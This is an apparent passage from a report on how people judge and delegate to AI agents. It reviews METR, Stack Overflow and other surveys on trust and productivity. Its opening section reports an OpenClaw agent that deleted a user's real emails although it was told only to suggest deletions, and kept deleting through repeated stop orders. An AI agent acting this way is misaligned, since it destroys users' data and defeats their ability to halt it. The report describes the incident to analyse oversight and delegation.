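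### From a test inbox to a real one

None of these logs records what a user believed, but in February 2026 one user published what she had believed. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had set up OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the students in the email experiment used, on a small computer at home. She tried it on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well.

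She then pointed it at her real inbox. She told it to suggest what she might archive or delete and to do nothing until she said to (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, the second time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

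Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit on how much text it can take in at once, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She was not certain that this was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

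Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. All rely on Yue's own posts, and TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened.

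PC Gamer quotes Yue calling the incident a rookie mistake and saying that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had worked on her toy inbox for weeks. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment similarly carried their beliefs from one kind of task to another. Yue's two tasks looked identical, and only the size of the inbox differed. If compaction was the cause, testing on a small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never triggers compaction.

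Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that is 95 percent accurate on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it gets all twenty steps right only 36 percent of the time. Someone who watched it do three-step tasks would see it succeed 86 percent of the time.

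Yue asked only for suggestions, so she had not delegated the deleting. She overrated the instruction meant to restrain the agent. It was a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could delete mail whether or not it still had that sentence. With permission to read her mail but not delete it, the agent could have lost the instruction without doing any harm. Trials on a test inbox could show her how good its suggestions were, but they did not justify letting it delete her real mail.

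The story spread because an expert in AI safety had made the mistake, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. People also share successes. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that his agent had emailed a dry cleaner to arrange a pickup of his clothes, then watched the doorbell camera to confirm it. Under-reliance rarely produces either kind of story. Some people who heard about Yue's inbox may have kept sorting their own email by hand, rightly or wrongly, but their choices wouldn't appear in agent logs, which don't record tasks that nobody delegated.

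## What users say in surveys about trust and gains

Logs of deployed agents cannot show what users believe, so researchers and companies survey users. They mostly ask how much people trust AI tools or gain from them. They seldom ask how often people think an agent succeeds at a particular kind of task, which is the belief that matters for the delegation threshold, and they rarely check the answers against measurements.

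### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

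Speed and value can differ because people do different work when they have AI. Suppose, in proportions taken from one of METR's examples, that a researcher works a 40-hour week and AI doesn't help with 36 of those hours. In the other four, she has an agent build a website for her project that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she could truthfully say that AI makes her 3.9 times as fast.

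But without AI she would have spent the four hours on research instead of building the website. If the website is worth as much to the project as six hours of research, her week is now worth 42 hours of her old work, a gain of 5 percent.

AI saves the most hours on tasks that take a long time by hand, and many of those previously went undone because they were not worth the time. People who switch to such tasks will therefore overstate their gain if they count the hours saved. METR also thinks it is ambiguous to ask people how much faster AI makes them. A researcher could be no faster on the tasks she would have done anyway, but faster on the mix of tasks she does now that she has AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff may answer company surveys based on their current tasks, which gives the higher figure.

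Hours saved can also understate AI's value, for example when AI lets someone do a valuable analysis they could not have done before. METR expects overstatement to be more common.

Respondents don't seem to have a firm figure for how much AI adds to the value of their work. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers two months to the first should answer one half to the second, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR was also surprised that the gap between reported gains in speed and in value was not larger. Some respondents may still have been thinking about speed when they answered the questions about value.

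### METR's doubts about the answers

Looking back, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025. The figure was 2 times for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure matches the speed-up that developers believed they had in its first trial, in which AI slowed them down. It is a little worrying that the self-reports agree on a figure that was wrong for the one group METR measured.

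METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR lists four possible explanations. Its staff know about the gap found earlier between perceived and measured gains, which may have made their estimates more accurate. The same knowledge may have made them too cautious. They may do different work from other respondents, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't separate it from the second, because knowing about the gap would lower the answers in both cases.

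Seven respondents claimed a gain of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each in detail. METR could examine public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain, or at least that any enormously more valuable work was not public. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects this person was producing more work, or working faster, rather than producing more valuable work. The last two gave too little information to judge.

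These were the most extreme answers in the survey, so they are weak evidence about the median, and METR does not find it implausible that average gains are as high as reported. It also acknowledges that its own bias could easily have affected how it read individual answers.

The sample is another weakness. METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's professional networks. About 2 percent of those it emailed responded, and people with unusual views on AI may have been more willing to respond. Respondents who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Practice may make people better at using AI, but people who gain more may also use it more, and enthusiasts may overstate their gains.

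METR also asked what people would give up to keep the tools, and the median respondent would sacrifice 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for one month. One would expect a large figure if AI doubled the value of someone's work, but METR considers this weak evidence. It had an AI model estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and the answers varied so much that some people would have paid more than their entire estimated wage. Most of the extra value also goes to employers, so they would be better people to ask. And people may pay for tools that make work easier without making it more valuable, which may be why some developers in METR's trial kept using Cursor.

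Self-reported gains have generally been larger than those measured in experiments. Libnanews' *Developers* cites an analysis of randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, covering 4,867 developers, in which those who used GitHub Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks a week, far less than a threefold gain. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain some of the difference.

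Other surveys record only whether users think AI helps. Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, reports a January survey of 403 American engineers and engineering students, in which 93 percent of those who used AI said it had saved them time. These answers may be mistaken, since some developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI was saving them time.

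JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 76 percent of regular AI users said they coded faster, while 58 percent of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output and 42 percent said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. If the first two figures cover the same people, at least a third of them reported both faster coding and more time reviewing, so a question about coding speed alone would miss their added review time.

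### Reasons for keeping a task

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 people who had used AI before. Each respondent considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker, and a team of both to complete it. The agent averaged 3.02, the human 3.41 and the team 3.43. Respondents therefore trusted the team about as much as the human alone, and 0.4 points more than the agent alone. Trust in the agent ranged from 2.49 for mental health and emotional support to 3.33 for learning.

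Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted the agent and how much of the task they would hand over to it. Those who rated their trust one point higher rated the amount they would hand over about half a point higher. This may overstate the effect of trust, because both ratings came from the same questionnaire and an enthusiast is likely to give high ratings on each.

Respondents had to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, then say how much of the task they would want it to do. Anyone who accepted that premise had no reason to hold back over doubts about the agent's ability. Trust still predicted the answers, so either some respondents did not accept the premise or their trust involved more than competence, such as whether the agent would act in their interest.

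Still, in 16 percent of cases respondents wanted the AI to do none of the task. The figure was 32 percent for mental health and emotional support and 10 percent for travel. Wheeler and colleagues gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of reasons to choose from. Some concern reliability, such as the consequences of an error. Others would apply even to a perfectly reliable agent, such as enjoyment of the activity, its personal nature, the need for human empathy, discomfort with sharing the information required, and having little to gain.

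People who worried more about fulfilment were less willing to delegate, but this difference was only about a sixth as large as the increase associated with trust. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas of life and had no clear association with delegation once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

Respondents also described in their own words how they would want the AI to help. They wanted it to do the job itself in 77 percent of answers about scheduling appointments, but asked for support or collaboration in 92 percent of answers about emotional distress. One person wanted the agent to find suitable appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this wish to keep control, but only 9 percent of the written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. The share of people who want such oversight may well be higher,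 since the question did not mention it and people may have taken it for granted.

### Developers' trust and their use of AI

The longest-running figures on trust and use come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). In the 2025 survey, 46 percent actively distrusted it.

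The 2026 survey, which closed in August, seems to reverse this, but it asked a different question. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026 it asked 14,304 people to choose among statements about when they trust the output. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", though its 2025 report had put that year's figure at 33 percent.

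| Statement chosen in 2026 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0 |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3 |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3 |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3 |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6 |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5 |

The 87 percent includes everyone except those who chose the fourth or last statement. A developer who trusts AI code only after checking it counts as trusting in 2026, but could reasonably have said in 2025 that he distrusted its accuracy. The two surveys therefore can't show whether trust rose or fell. The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools, which is distinct from trust, barely changed, from 60 to 62 percent.

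The figures for use are also hard to compare across years. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17 percent of the 2026 respondents use no AI tools, so about 83 percent do. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the question changed from AI in the development process to AI in the respondent's role at work. A programmer who uses a chatbot only to write emails would count as a user in 2026 but perhaps not in 2025.

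Stack Overflow also recruits respondents mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Developers who now take their questions to an AI instead of the site are probably less likely to see the survey, so it may miss some of the heaviest AI users.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the 2025 survey with a shorter one from April 2026 and finds that the share of respondents using agents daily at work rose from 14 to 37 percent. Differences in question wording alone can't easily explain an increase that large.

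### Why people use tools they don't trust

Use can rise while trust falls if checking is quick. If instructing and checking took the accountant 5 minutes instead of 15 and failures left nothing to clean up, her threshold would be 0.08, so an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts would be worth trying. She could reasonably use it every day and truthfully say that she doesn't trust it. The most popular answer in the 2026 survey, trusting the output when it is easy to verify, reflects c in the formula at least as much as the agent's success rate.

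This defence works only if people check. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96 percent did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. So at least 48 percent did not fully trust the code but still did not always check it.

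That is less alarming than it sounds, because few programmers would fully trust a colleague's code either, and 88 percent of the respondents used AI for prototypes, where a mistake does little harm. But 58 percent also used it for critical services, and 38 percent found AI code harder to review than code written by people. Sonar's customers worry about unchecked code, which gives the company a reason to stress the gap. In Anthropic's logs, though, users approved nearly every action that an agent proposed, so claims of careful checking also deserve some suspicion.

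Users may also trust AI with only some tasks. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know and 61 percent use it to debug, while only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. A developer who has learned where agents fail may think less of them overall but use them more for his other work, and a single question about trust in AI would record only his lower opinion.

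Using AI on familiar code makes sense for someone who wants to check the result, but it may not save time. In METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced developers more on the kinds of task they knew well. The tools have changed since then, and Stack Overflow's question about tasks does not cover whether AI saved time on them.

The Decoder reports that most developers in the 2025 survey spent more time fixing AI code than they had expected. Trust may therefore also have fallen because developers started out too optimistic. If so, the drop would have made their beliefs more accurate, even though the tools were improving.

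Finally, some people use AI because they feel they have to. Stack Overflow says that executive sponsorship is shaping which tools companies use, and suggests that students and academic researchers use agents less because they lack workplace productivity goals. Its survey supports this for academic researchers, 28 percent of whom use agents daily, compared with 40 percent of developers. But students are close to developers, at 38 percent.

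Pressure to use AI doesn't always come from a boss. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), says his manager isn't pushing him to use AI but he will be left behind if he doesn't keep up, so his use of agents would be poor evidence of how reliable he thinks they are.

### What managers believe

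A manager's wrong belief about agents can affect the delegation decisions of a whole team, yet there is little evidence about how accurate managers' beliefs are. In Stack Overflow's April survey, half of the senior executives said they used agents daily, a larger share than among developers. The survey did not check their beliefs against any measurement. METR knows of only one study that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. That study was METR's own first trial, and its participants were developers.

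METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers about the gains of their company's employees. It reasons that they are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI pays off, and might give more grounded and less biased answers. Managers see the work of many people and may remember what their team produced before it had agents. But outside experts predicted the result of the first trial less accurately than the developers did. Those experts did not know the teams, so they are an imperfect stand-in for managers.

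Managers may also be looking at the measures that make AI look best. The company that set out to double its pull requests per engineer roughly did so, but only part of the rise seemed to be due to AI. An executive who saw only the count could easily credit AI with all of it. Uber reported in August 2026 that agents account for more than 70 percent of its pull requests. As Libnanews points out, pull requests vary greatly in size, so this does not mean that AI does 70 percent of the work.

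### Better questions

Perceived reliability is a belief, so asking people is a natural way to measure it. Surveys can also show why someone keeps a task instead of delegating it, which logs can't record, and they are cheap enough to run inside AI companies, where experiments are expensive. They can't establish how much time or value people gain, because respondents don't know what they would have done without AI. A large sample doesn't fix this, because thirty thousand people can share the same misconception.

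METR recommends that AI companies define the question carefully, ask about value instead of speed, survey managers too, and get enough responses. It would also shorten its own survey, because many participants complained of fatigue.

METR suggests asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully because they might be held to the figure they name. METR would also put the question to employers, who receive most of the value, and ask about other work tools for comparison. If people demanded nearly as much to give up their calendar software, for example, 29 percent of a salary would look less impressive.

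METR also wants to survey the same people again to compare the 2.5-fold gain they forecast for March 2027 with the gain they report then. This would check their forecasts only against their own later estimates, so someone who overestimates the gain by the same proportion both times would appear to have forecast it perfectly.
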